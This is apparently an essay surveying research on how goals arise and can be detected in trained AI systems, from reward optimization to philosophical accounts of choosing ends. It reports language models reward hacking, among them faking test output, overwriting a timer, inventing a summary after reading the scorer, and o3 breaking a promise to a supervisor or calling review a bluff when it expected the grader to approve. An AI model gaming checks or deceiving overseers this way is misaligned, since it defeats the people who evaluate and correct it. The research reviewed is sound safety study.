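Training selects systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it favors wanting anything that goes along with reward, such as reaching a corner, just as strongly as wanting reward itself. This is convincing for a mouse trained only on mazes, but less so for a system trained on mazes, sonnets and computer programs, because cheese and corners go along with reward only in the mazes, while a good score goes along with it in all three. Turner allowed that broad training might reinforce a concern with reward for this reason. He has since added that language models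 read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022.

He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A diner of this kind would choose the reward that comes from eating pizza over the pizza itself. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward or searching for ways to get it.

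*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports an experiment with the kind of training that Turner discussed. The agents' reward tracked a simulated need, which they could also relieve without doing the task. In both tasks, they ended their runs with the need relieved and the task unsolved. This is *wireheading*, which *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines as tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage.

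These agents come close to Turner's definition, since they took the reward and left the task. But solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked, so an agent that calculated how to get the most reward would have solved it. The result therefore fits Turner's account of the mechanism better than the idea that the agents were calculating their reward. They presumably stumbled on relief more easily than on a solution, and the updates strengthened whatever led to relief. The result also shows that this mechanism can produce wireheading without the agents needing to think about reward. A modest penalty for relieving the need was enough to bring them back to the task.

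### What reward hacking shows

Language models that write software sometimes cheat, for example by writing a program that just prints the answers the tests expect. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and some of them took it as proof that Turner was wrong. In a reply, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he distinguishes two behaviors that go by that name. *Specification gaming* is finding an unintended way to produce a high-scoring result, while *reward optimization* is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that computes it. Turner classes nearly all the known cases, including the fake programs, as specification gaming.

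Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether reinforcement learning encourages such behaviour. They compared four pairs of models. Developers had made the second model in each pair by giving the first more training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Across eight settings, the second model in every pair gamed its instructions more often than the first, by 32 to 170 per cent. In one setting, the model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article.

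That looks like more than a habit, since the model inspected how it would be scored and acted on what it found. It still doesn't show that the score was its end. A commenter on Turner's reply suggests that such models want to "solve the task", where "task" means something closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Another raises the case of a model that had to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer so that it always read zero. This seems to be tampering with the measurement, but a third commenter considers the timer an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of it. The dispute is partly about where the reward function begins, and settling it wouldn't show what the model was after.

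The best evidence for Turner's side comes from a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them access to the code that computed their own reward. According to Turner, the models altered that code in 8 of about 33,000 trials, although the reward function was plainly broken. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, agrees that the rate was very low and notes that the series of tasks was artificial. But it reports that no one had trained the models to alter the code, and that further training against gaming didn't eliminate the behaviour.

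This is good evidence that the models had no strong interest in their reward signal, but weaker evidence about whether they cared how they scored, because even a student who works only for marks may never think of breaking into the examiner's office. Turner acknowledges that the experiment covers only tampering.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to find out whether a student works for marks is to see whom she follows when her teacher and examiner disagree. Suppose the cellist is taking an exam. Her teacher likes a plain tone, but she hears that the examiner likes a lot of vibrato. If she adds vibrato, but would have played plainly had she heard that their tastes were reversed, she is playing for the examiner.

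Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a similar experiment on language models. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever scores or monitors its output) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so neither copy could simply imitate what it had read.

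The researchers then set a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish only by using it. They tested two versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
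|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at about the higher rate even before reading the documents. But once it learned that the grader rewards honesty, it nearly always kept its promise, even though it had also learned that the company's leaders wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, showed a similar pattern.

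Højmark and colleagues also ran tests on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its preferences between users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the model from late in training was just better at absorbing documents. However, the evidence that the tendency grew was mixed on two of the four main tests.

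Training models to cheat had a similar effect. In one coding-style test, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version that had learned to cheat on its tests shifted by 86. The increase was smaller in another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* also reports some evidence that rewarding mild cheating makes models cheat in other contexts. But a model that cheats may not be seeking reward. The researchers' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, points out that it may have learned one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering what is rewarded.

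This is the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model aim at its score. Turner had warned that a model's written remarks about reward might be imprecise or repeated from stories about AI. Neither possibility easily explains why changing the model's beliefs about the grader changes its behavior. The late version also passes part of Turner's test for a reward optimizer, because it usually gave up the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

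But it was one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the method worked only after much adjustment to the documents. Turner predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not by itself turn a system into a reward optimizer. He would count that prediction as false only if the model also tried to take control of the reward signal, which it did not. Researchers can certainly produce something like a reward optimizer on purpose. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit the biases of the program that scores it and to hide that it does so.

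Højmark and colleagues think reward-seeking may be hard to remove. Moving the coin in a few training levels taught the cartoon character to pursue the coin, because running right was no longer enough to get the reward. But a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will get full reward wherever the designers move the coin. Unless the grader is wrong or the model misjudges what it rewards, training can't distinguish this model from one that cares about the task.

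The reward plays no part in these tests because the parameters are fixed. The late version of o3 was acting for the approval of a grader it had read about in invented documents. As with the cat at the empty mousehole, the obvious explanation is that something inside the model represents what isn't there. Højmark and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Anthropic's tests of another model, Claude Fable 5. When engineers suppressed that model's internal representation of a grader during training, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

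### What these accounts take a goal to be

All of this work is about which objective a system pursues and how it came to pursue it. Each account depends on an assumption about what it is to pursue an objective, and these assumptions differ.

| Account | What it takes to pursue an objective |
|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | The system's behaviour fits the pursuit of some reward better than it fits an unoptimized policy |
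| Hubinger and colleagues | The system searches for what scores well on an objective it represents |
| Turner, on reward | The system reliably chooses reward when reward and the task come apart |
| Højmark and colleagues, on reward | The system represents a grader, and its beliefs about the grader change what it does |

Langosco and colleagues' definition is a version of the view that a system has a goal when a goal best explains its behaviour. When they tested it on a small grid, it assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a policy which kept going to the goal's old position was pursuing something, and only 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues, and Højmark and colleagues, instead look for inner states that play a certain role. Turner's definition concerns only choices. A mouse with a bundle of useful habits could therefore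 have a goal on the first account and none on the second, even if both sides agreed about how the mouse works.

Butlin makes a learning history part of what it is to have a goal. None of the four does, although they all use training to explain why a system has the goal it has. They also don't require the system to see its objective as worth pursuing, or to have been able to decline it. Someone who thinks that ends must be chosen can therefore accept every result and say that the late version of o3 had a learned goal but no end. She would be wrong only if she added that the only objective a machine can have is the one its designers gave it.

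Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether the grader's approval was a final end or an instrumental one. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or to prevent further training from changing something else it pursues. One test would be whether it still seeks approval that leads to nothing else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an attempt at a very simple test, in which a version of o3 from late in the same kind of training had to choose between following an instruction about which number to give and following a hint about what would score well. It often followed the hint, sometimes even after a warning that people would review its reasoning, which it dismissed as a bluff. It did not follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward". The finished o3 followed the hint less often. But the late version's reasoning about what the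 testers wanted, and what they wanted it to think they wanted, had so many layers that the researchers could not tell which kind of reward-seeker it was.

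## How well goals can be detected in trained systems

Researchers who want to know what a trained system is pursuing can compare its behaviour with the best way of reaching some goal, change its circumstances, or examine its internal states. They can check these methods on a system that has been told what to pursue. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, which they told to find its way through mazes to a marked square.

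### A language model in a maze

The model received each maze as a grid of characters showing its own position, the goal and the walls, and chose one move at a time. The mazes came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze with no loops. The researchers generated ten mazes for each combination and ran the model ten times in each. They used a standard search algorithm to find the best moves.

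The model made optimal moves 97 per cent of the time in the smallest mazes and 79 per cent in the largest. The rate also fell from 100 per cent with no obstacles to 67 per cent with the densest walls. The lower scores don't show that the model was pursuing the goal less, since someone who gets lost in a large city still wants to reach the station.

The researchers then rotated the mazes, reflected them, swapped their rows with their columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes keep the shortest route the same length, and they made no statistically significant difference to the model's results. This is some evidence that the model doesn't just have a habit of going one way, as the maze mouse did. But the evidence is weaker if the goals already lay in all directions, because a habit of going up and right would then help in as many of the altered mazes as it hurt, and the average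 would stay the same.

The model sometimes picked up keys it did not need. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still took the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves brought it closer to the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of those runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same maze without a key.

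Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it stressed that the model had to pick up a key before opening a door. The 75 per cent is less striking than it sounds, because non-optimal moves were rare and a random step in an open space has about an even chance of leading towards any given square. Still, someone who described the model as simply trying to reach the goal would not have predicted the detours.

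### Whether a model does its best

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be bad at measuring them, or it may be good at measuring and not bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and score it as

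GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but the readings are unreliable. To test how well it measures, the researchers separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate the towers that an agent with those errors would build if it always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random pairs average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17, and the model's own towers 16, the model scores 0.5, because it achieved half of the simulated agent's gain over random pairs. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as the simulated ones.

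In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four such tasks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what it was capable of.

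To check whether the models were just losing track in long conversations, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves. The eight models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

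The score measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once might then be pursuing brevity as hard as it can. The experiments also excluded reasoning models because they kept making up the results of their own actions, so the findings are a poor guide to the systems people use now.

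### Why behaviour leaves goals open

Working out a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Its basic difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same policy. Suppose a mouse in a corridor of three squares always walks to the right-hand end and stays there. It would do this if each moment at the end earned a reward of 1 and the other squares earned 0, or if the middle square earned 1 and the end earned 2. If every square earned 0, all policies would be equally good, including this one.

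An experiment can rule out some of these possibilities. If someone blocks the end of the corridor and the mouse settles in the middle, the middle probably has some value for it. Arghal and colleagues report a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that such experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal, given four assumptions:

- Nothing relevant about the environment is hidden.
- The agent always chooses what maximises its expected utility.
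- It generalises perfectly to new environments.
- The observer can design environments and test the agent in them.

To see why these assumptions help, suppose an observer offers the mouse a choice between a guaranteed crumb and some chance of cheese. If it switches to the cheese when the chance rises above one in ten, and getting nothing is worth 0, then cheese is worth ten times as much to it as a crumb. Without the second assumption, the mouse might have switched by mistake. Without the third, its choices in the experiment might not show what it pursues elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet these assumptions. Their own model clearly didn't meet the second, since it often made poor moves in dense mazes.

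Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this for agents that act on an internal model of how the world works. In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, aiming to make as many patients well as possible. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works among its training patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a separate drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under the example's equations, the AI could have either of two models of the disease.

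| Situation | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, on one model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, on the other model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything that anyone could have observed in training, but they recommend different treatments for the new patients.

An observer can't be sure that the AI would not choose A, because only 40 per cent of the training patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces. All of these did well on B and half did well on A, which makes 40 and 20 per cent of all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond at that blood pressure. The AI might believe that all of them would do well on A and none on B, so that A would work for 80 per cent of all patients and B for 40. If 90 per cent of the training patients had had that blood pressure and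 responded in the same proportions, B would work for at least 90 per cent and A for at most 55, and an observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

Bellot and colleagues give general conditions under which an observer can rule out a decision by an AI. If the AI knows that something has changed but the observer doesn't know what the AI takes the change to be, the observer can't rule out any decision. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions. They also prove that an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, when fairness means that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

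All of this assumes the observer knows the goal. If the AI has learned some substitute for it, and the observer doesn't know how the two are related, the AI's past behaviour doesn't rule out anything it might do in new situations. But suppose the observer knows that whenever the patient is well by the doctors' measure, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the patient is also well by the AI's measure. The observer can then set limits on how strongly the AI might prefer one treatment, although in this example the limits are too wide to rule out a preference for either.

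### Making the outcome worthless

Animal psychologists use a test called *outcome devaluation* to find out whether an animal acts for an outcome or from habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, for example by giving the rat a drug that makes it ill after it eats them. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer produces pellets, so the rat can't learn from new ones that pressing isn't worthwhile. If it presses much less than a rat that still likes the pellets, its pressing depended on expecting pellets and wanting them. If it presses just as much, it was probably acting from habit. Devaluation often reduces pressing after moderate training but often has little effect after very long training.

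Everitt and colleagues mention the test as one used on people, but they measure effort and persistence in their own experiments. They acknowledge that one measure, the number of times a model measures a block, can't distinguish deliberate from habitual behaviour, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. Habit can also produce persistence in animals, as with the rat that keeps pressing for pellets it no longer wants.

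The mouse at the fork that has only its Q-learning estimates would fail this test, while the one that searches ahead would pass if it reassessed the cheese's value each time. The useless key in the language model's maze looks like a devalued outcome, but the researchers hadn't first trained the model to fetch keys for a reward and then removed the keys' value.

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closer. A late version of o3 mostly stopped breaking its promise after learning that its grader rewarded honesty. Like the rat, the model changed its behaviour without further rewards. But the documents changed which action the model expected the grader to approve of, whereas devaluation would have made the grader's approval worthless to the model. To do that, researchers might train a model on documents in which high scores no longer affect anything, then see whether it still seeks them.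 Telling it in the prompt that scores don't matter would be less informative, since it might take this as an instruction to ignore them.

### Reading a goal from inside

Arghal and colleagues also looked for the goal in the maze model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They recorded activations just before and just after the model wrote out its reasoning. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict what was in a square from these numbers and the square's coordinates. They trained other probes, called plan decoders, to predict the model's next ten moves.

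| What the probe had to predict | Result |
|---|---|
| Contents of each square in 11 by 11 mazes, linear probe | 39% correct |
| The same, probe with an extra layer | 76% correct |
| Which square held the goal | It found 83–99% of goals, but also marked nearby squares |
| Which square held the model | It found 72–100% of positions, but also marked nearby squares |
| Next move, before reasoning | 42% correct (25% by chance) |
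| Next move, after reasoning | 66% correct (25% by chance) |
| Next five moves, before reasoning | 7.3% entirely correct (0.1% by chance) |

When the probe was limited to one square for the location of the goal or the model, it was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. After the model reasoned, its next move was easier to decode but the layout of the maze was harder, with accuracy on the contents of squares falling from 75 to 60 per cent. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the maze to its immediate choice.

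A decoder might succeed by solving the maze itself instead of reading the model's plan. To guard against this, the researchers made the decoder predict all ten moves at once, so that it couldn't use one predicted move to work out the next, and tried decoders of three sizes. The largest did not consistently do best, though it would be expected to if the decoders were solving the maze themselves. The figure used for chance is rather low, however, because it assumes that each move is independent of the others. Routes often continue in the same direction, so a decoder that identified only the first move could predict the next four much better than chance.

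On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map that the probe decoded from the model. This suggests that some mistakes came from an inaccurate map of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But some matches would happen by chance, since almost any inaccurate map makes some bad moves look good. In all five sizes of maze, the model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded one. The decoded map is therefore at best an imprecise version of the information the model acts on.

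To find out whether the model uses what the probes read, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a maze where the goal or the model was somewhere else. In 456 trials that replaced activations in a single layer, the model's move never changed. Replacing them in every layer did change the move, but only at the text of the maze or just before the model gave its answer. In 144 control trials where the same move was right in both mazes, the replacement made no difference, so it wasn't simply disrupting the model. But replacing everything the network has computed about the text of a maze is close to showing it a different maze, so the result doesn't identify a state that represents the goal.

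Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use activations to look for goal-directedness without identifying the goal. They reason that a goal-directed policy should be close to the best one for many *sparse* reward functions, which reward only a few situations and so require planning ahead. They generate policies in two ways, one of which should produce more goal-directed policies. A classifier then estimates the probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed source, and the policy's score is p/(1 − p). A policy that seems equally likely to have come from either source scores 1, and one with a p of 0.8 scores 4.

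Xu and Rivera trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. The loss counted every token of the text for some copies, and only one or ten tokens for others. A classifier that learned to tell the copies apart by their activations could also do so for copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed the ten-token copies between the other two kinds. This shows that the type of training leaves a recognisable trace. It is much less clear that the trace is goal-directedness, and Rajcic and Søgaard object to equating goal-directedness with sparsity. All the copies learned to predict the text of worked problems, and it would be odd to conclude that one was more goal-directed because its loss counted fewer tokens. In small artificial environments, where Xu and Rivera could compute the best policies exactly, their classifiers told policies that were optimal for some reward from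 random ones, but had trouble telling sparse rewards from dense ones.

Probe results also depend on the labels researchers use. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss networks trained on the board game Othello, where results differed greatly depending on whether researchers labelled the board by colour or by player. They also doubt that probes can separate believing something from accepting it for practical purposes. A barrister may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent without believing it, and in court she would behave much the same either way. To tell belief from acceptance, one would have to change the evidence or the stakes and see what she did. Friedman and Duede conclude that work on the internals of language models needs careful study of behaviour in many contexts. This is compatible with Arghal and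 colleagues' view that behaviour alone is not enough.

### What a located goal would settle

Suppose researchers also find a small pattern of activations in gpt-oss-20b that encodes the goal's location, and changing only that pattern makes the model move to a different square. For those who take goals to be inner states, this would be strong evidence of a goal, because it would show that a representation guides the model's moves. But the pattern might represent only where the letter G is, which a model told to count the walls or avoid G might represent too. Researchers would therefore need to find a state that differs between approaching G and avoiding it, and that has the same effect in mazes the model has never seen. Those who also require a goal to have the right history would ask whether training produced this state because of what it represents.

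Finding the pattern would matter less to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, since on their account the model's corrections on the way to G were already enough for it to have G as an end. The pattern could still help with the problem of the empty mousehole by showing which of several possible targets the system was tracking when none of them was there. But this would mean appealing to the kind of inner state that their account left out.

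An interpretationist might use the pattern as evidence of a different or additional goal if it helped her predict moves that she could not predict from the goal of reaching G, such as the detours to useless keys. She would not need the pattern if the goal of reaching G fitted everything the model did. MacDermott and colleagues hope to bring internal evidence into their measure by scoring a network against utility functions defined over its hidden states.

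The pattern would do little to settle the main question for someone who thinks ends have to be chosen. It would show that the model contained information about the square and used it, but a person can walk to a square on a stage because the director told her to, without seeing any point in being there. Friedman and Duede cite a list of features that a system typically has when it desires something, including dispositions to believe that the thing is good and to attend to reasons for having it. The maze experiments didn't test for either, and nothing in the mazes gave the model a reason to think that reaching G was good, or that it wasn't.

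## Whether a system can choose or give up its objectives

The language model in the mazes would have chosen reaching G as an end only if it had adopted that end for reasons and could have declined it. When people say that machines already set their own goals, they may mean that a system breaks a goal into sub-goals, that it picks among goals by a fixed standard, or that it revises the standard itself for reasons. The cellist sets a sub-goal when she practises the left hand of a hard bar by itself. She picks by a fixed standard if she always works on whichever piece is improving fastest. She would revise that standard if she came to think that fast improvement was a poor reason to play a piece.

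### Agents that set their own goals

Sub-goals are common in machines. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one of the methods that Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) review in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a high-level policy sets a series of goals for a low-level one. If the system controls a mouse in a maze, the upper level might pick a doorway, and the lower level would find a way to walk there. If the upper level earns reward only when the mouse gets the cheese, it learns to pick doorways that lead to cheese. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, hold that being in control requires the ability to reset goals as well as to set them. The upper level can change which doorway the mouse heads for, but it can't replace getting the cheese with another goal.

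*Autotelic* agents (from the Greek for "self" and "end") receive no task from outside. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description together with a function that measures progress towards it. At the start of each run, the agent picks a goal, such as reaching a particular square in a maze. It acts, stores what happened, uses the goal's function to compute its own reward, and updates its policy. If it lands on a different square, it can also treat the run as a successful example of reaching that square.

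An autotelic agent can pursue goals that nobody gave it. The program IMAGINE, for example, makes new goals by recombining the language of old ones. After encountering "grow the red plant" and "grasp the blue chair", such a program might set out to grow the blue chair. A random sentence generator could also have produced that goal, so inventing a goal is different from judging that it is worth pursuing.

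Whether an agent sets its own goals can also depend on what one counts as part of the agent. Agent57, a reinforcement-learning program, picks a number at the start of each training run that balances outside rewards against rewards it generates internally. Its developers treated this mechanism as a way of shaping the reward, separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if the mechanism is counted as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals. The code is the same either way, so being autotelic in this sense can't be what distinguishes beings that have ends.

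### Picking goals by progress

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, built a program that controls a simulated robot arm in front of two cubes. It can practise reaching a point, pushing a cube, picking one up and placing it, or stacking one on the other. In about a tenth of its runs, the program tests itself. For each kind of goal, it takes its success rate over a recent batch of tests and subtracts the rate over the batch before. The result is its *learning progress*, LP. It then picks goal i with probability

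p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LP_i| / (|LP_1| + … + |LP_N|)

where N is the number of kinds of goal and ε is the share of picks that it makes at random.

Suppose there are two goals, A and B. Success on A has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 and success on B from 0.90 to 0.91, so learning progress is 0.3 on A and 0.01 on B. Without random picks, the program practises A thirty times as often as B, although it is much better at B. If one pick in five is random, it practises A about seven times as often.

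| Stage | Success on A | Success on B | Share of picks for A, none random | Share for A, one in five random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 97% | 87% |
| Later | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.71 | 5% | 14% |

In the later stage, the program has nearly mastered A and is forgetting B. The formula doesn't distinguish improvement from decline, so the program goes back to B.

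The designers wrote the four kinds of goal and the formula that selects among them by progress, though nobody decided in advance when the arm would practise stacking. Nothing the program learns about cubes could count as a reason against selecting goals this way. If the list had included knocking cubes onto the floor, the program would have practised that for as long as it kept improving.

### Subjective functions

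Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks where objective functions come from in the first place. He proposes that an agent could get its goals from a *subjective function*, a higher-order objective that depends on the agent's own internal state. His main example is *expected prediction error*. Suppose an agent sets itself a goal and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there. V is the discounted reward that it will actually get on average, and V̂ is its own estimate of V. The prediction error at each step has the same form as the correction in Q-learning:

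δ = R + γ · V̂(next situation) − V̂(present situation)

When one adds up the discounted errors, the estimate that enters at one step cancels at the next. If the estimates hold still in the meantime, all that remains is

U = V − V̂

for the situation at the start. The agent picks the goal with the highest U, which is the one that will exceed its expectations most. The figures below are invented.

| Possible goal for a mouse | V | V̂ | U |
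|---|---|---|---|
| A doorway it has just discovered | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A doorway it has reached a hundred times | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A square behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A square it wrongly thinks is easy to reach | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

A mouse that picked the goal with the highest V would always go to the familiar doorway. Gershman's agent instead goes to the new one, and loses interest once its estimate has caught up. This also protects against a kind of self-deception, in which an agent that could choose its own rewards would reward itself everywhere. Its estimates would then rise to match, and U would fall to zero.

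The agent has to predict how wrong its own estimate is, which is difficult because with that information it could correct the estimate. It would need a separate clue, such as how wrong its earlier estimates were for similar goals. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

The function is subjective in that two agents in the same maze can pick different goals because they have different expectations. Both still follow the same formula, and neither can choose to stop valuing surprise. The same may be partly true of people. Gershman describes an experiment in which adults told four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil, and most took one within easy reach. Children invited to make a game of it tended to choose a pencil they had to jump for. He suggests that they were choosing a goal with a less predictable and more informative result. A goal that a child seems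 to have invented freely can thus come from a constant preference for surprise.

Gershman also mentions that having a baby can radically change what a person finds rewarding. The person's standard changes, but she need not have revised it in response to reasons. A new mother may stop caring about concerts without having judged anything about them, just as a blow to the head might change what she cares about.

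### The regress

Suppose engineers added a component that could replace the robot arm's formula with a better one. The component would need its own standard for what makes a formula better, just as the device that adjusted a thermostat to limit the heating bill needed a target of its own. The argument is general:

1. To select something in view of reasons, an agent needs a standard that settles what counts as a reason.
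2. Either the agent selected that standard in view of reasons, or it did not.
3. If it did, it relied on a further standard, and the same question arises about that one.
4. No agent can make infinitely many selections.
5. So every selection rests in the end on a standard that the agent did not select.

This is as much a problem for people as for machines. The cellist chose the cello because she preferred the sound of strings, but she never chose that preference. If choosing an end required her to have chosen everything she judged it by, no one has ever chosen one. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) rejects a similar demand. He writes that free will would be impossible if it required control over everything that had shaped one's personality, preferences and beliefs, and judges don't require such control of defendants.

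### Where the choosing can stop

In a 1971 paper, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons are distinguished by having desires about which of their desires should move them. He described one addict who craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving, and another who has the same craving and is glad of it. Frankfurt used the word *wanton* for a being that doesn't care which of its desires moves it, though it may still be clever at getting what it wants. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on whether AI systems might matter morally, describes the ability to have desires about one's own desires as part of reflective agency.

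The regress seems to start again, because one can ask whether the addict also wants to have his desire to be free of the craving. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question remains for him. He later compared this to checking a sum. Someone can always check it again, but he may reasonably stop once he is satisfied that the answer is right. The reply ends the regress without requiring anyone to choose a highest standard. Its weakness is that people can also be satisfied because they are exhausted or brainwashed.

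The robot arm is a wanton about progress, in Frankfurt's sense, because nothing in it favors or opposes its being drawn to progress. Engineers could easily add a second layer to a system, such as a monitor that detects and suppresses a coding agent's tendency to cheat on tests. But Frankfurt's unwilling addict sides with one of his own desires, whereas a monitor might only enforce what someone else wants. It would be better evidence of taking a side if an agent discovered such a tendency in itself and acted against it without being asked.

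In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) proposes that an AI system must be able to evaluate itself and change as a result, among other conditions, to be a person. He reports that language models trained to take risks can describe themselves as taking risks, even though the training examples never mention it. That shows some knowledge of a tendency, but a model could have that knowledge without wanting to keep or lose the tendency. Ward knew of no work that had tested AI systems for self-reflection that changes their goals.

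Another American philosopher, Christine Korsgaard, argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. The cellist might feel like skipping her father's birthday to practise, and ask whether she could do that and still think of herself as his daughter. If someone asks why she should care about being a daughter, Korsgaard answers that a being who needs reasons has to see itself in some such way, and so has to value being a creature that needs reasons. She thinks a reflective agent can't reject this last value, because it would need a reason to do so. Critics can answer that people don't necessarily value what they have to rely on, since they can't help breathing but most of them don't prize it.

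A machine that met Korsgaard's condition would need an inclination, the ability to ask whether to act on it, and a tendency to hold back when the answer was no. A language model can write out all these steps. It may even have something like the cellist's view of herself as a daughter, since developers train it to play the part of a helpful assistant. But to meet the condition, its written verdict must control what it does next. Korsgaard would also ask whether the model was aware of the inclination as its own, and a written sentence beginning with "I" is poor evidence of that.

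For Aquinas, the regress ends at happiness, which everyone wills without choosing it. Any program that selects goals likewise has a highest standard that it didn't choose. But happiness is so broad that nearly anything can give the cellist a reason for or against learning the cello, including its cost, her father's loneliness and how she feels on Wednesday mornings. For the robot arm, only changes in success rates can count for or against stacking cubes. Many more things could therefore lead the cellist to give up an end, and this difference doesn't depend on her having chosen her highest standard.

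The argument for the regress leaves out that people can also judge their standards by one another. The cellist may judge her ambition by her concern for her father, and a year later judge that concern by her sense of what she owes herself. She always takes some standards for granted while she questions another, but she could question any of them at another time. A machine could do the same, without needing a standard that came from nowhere, if it had several standards and each could change the weight of the others.

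### Being able to decline

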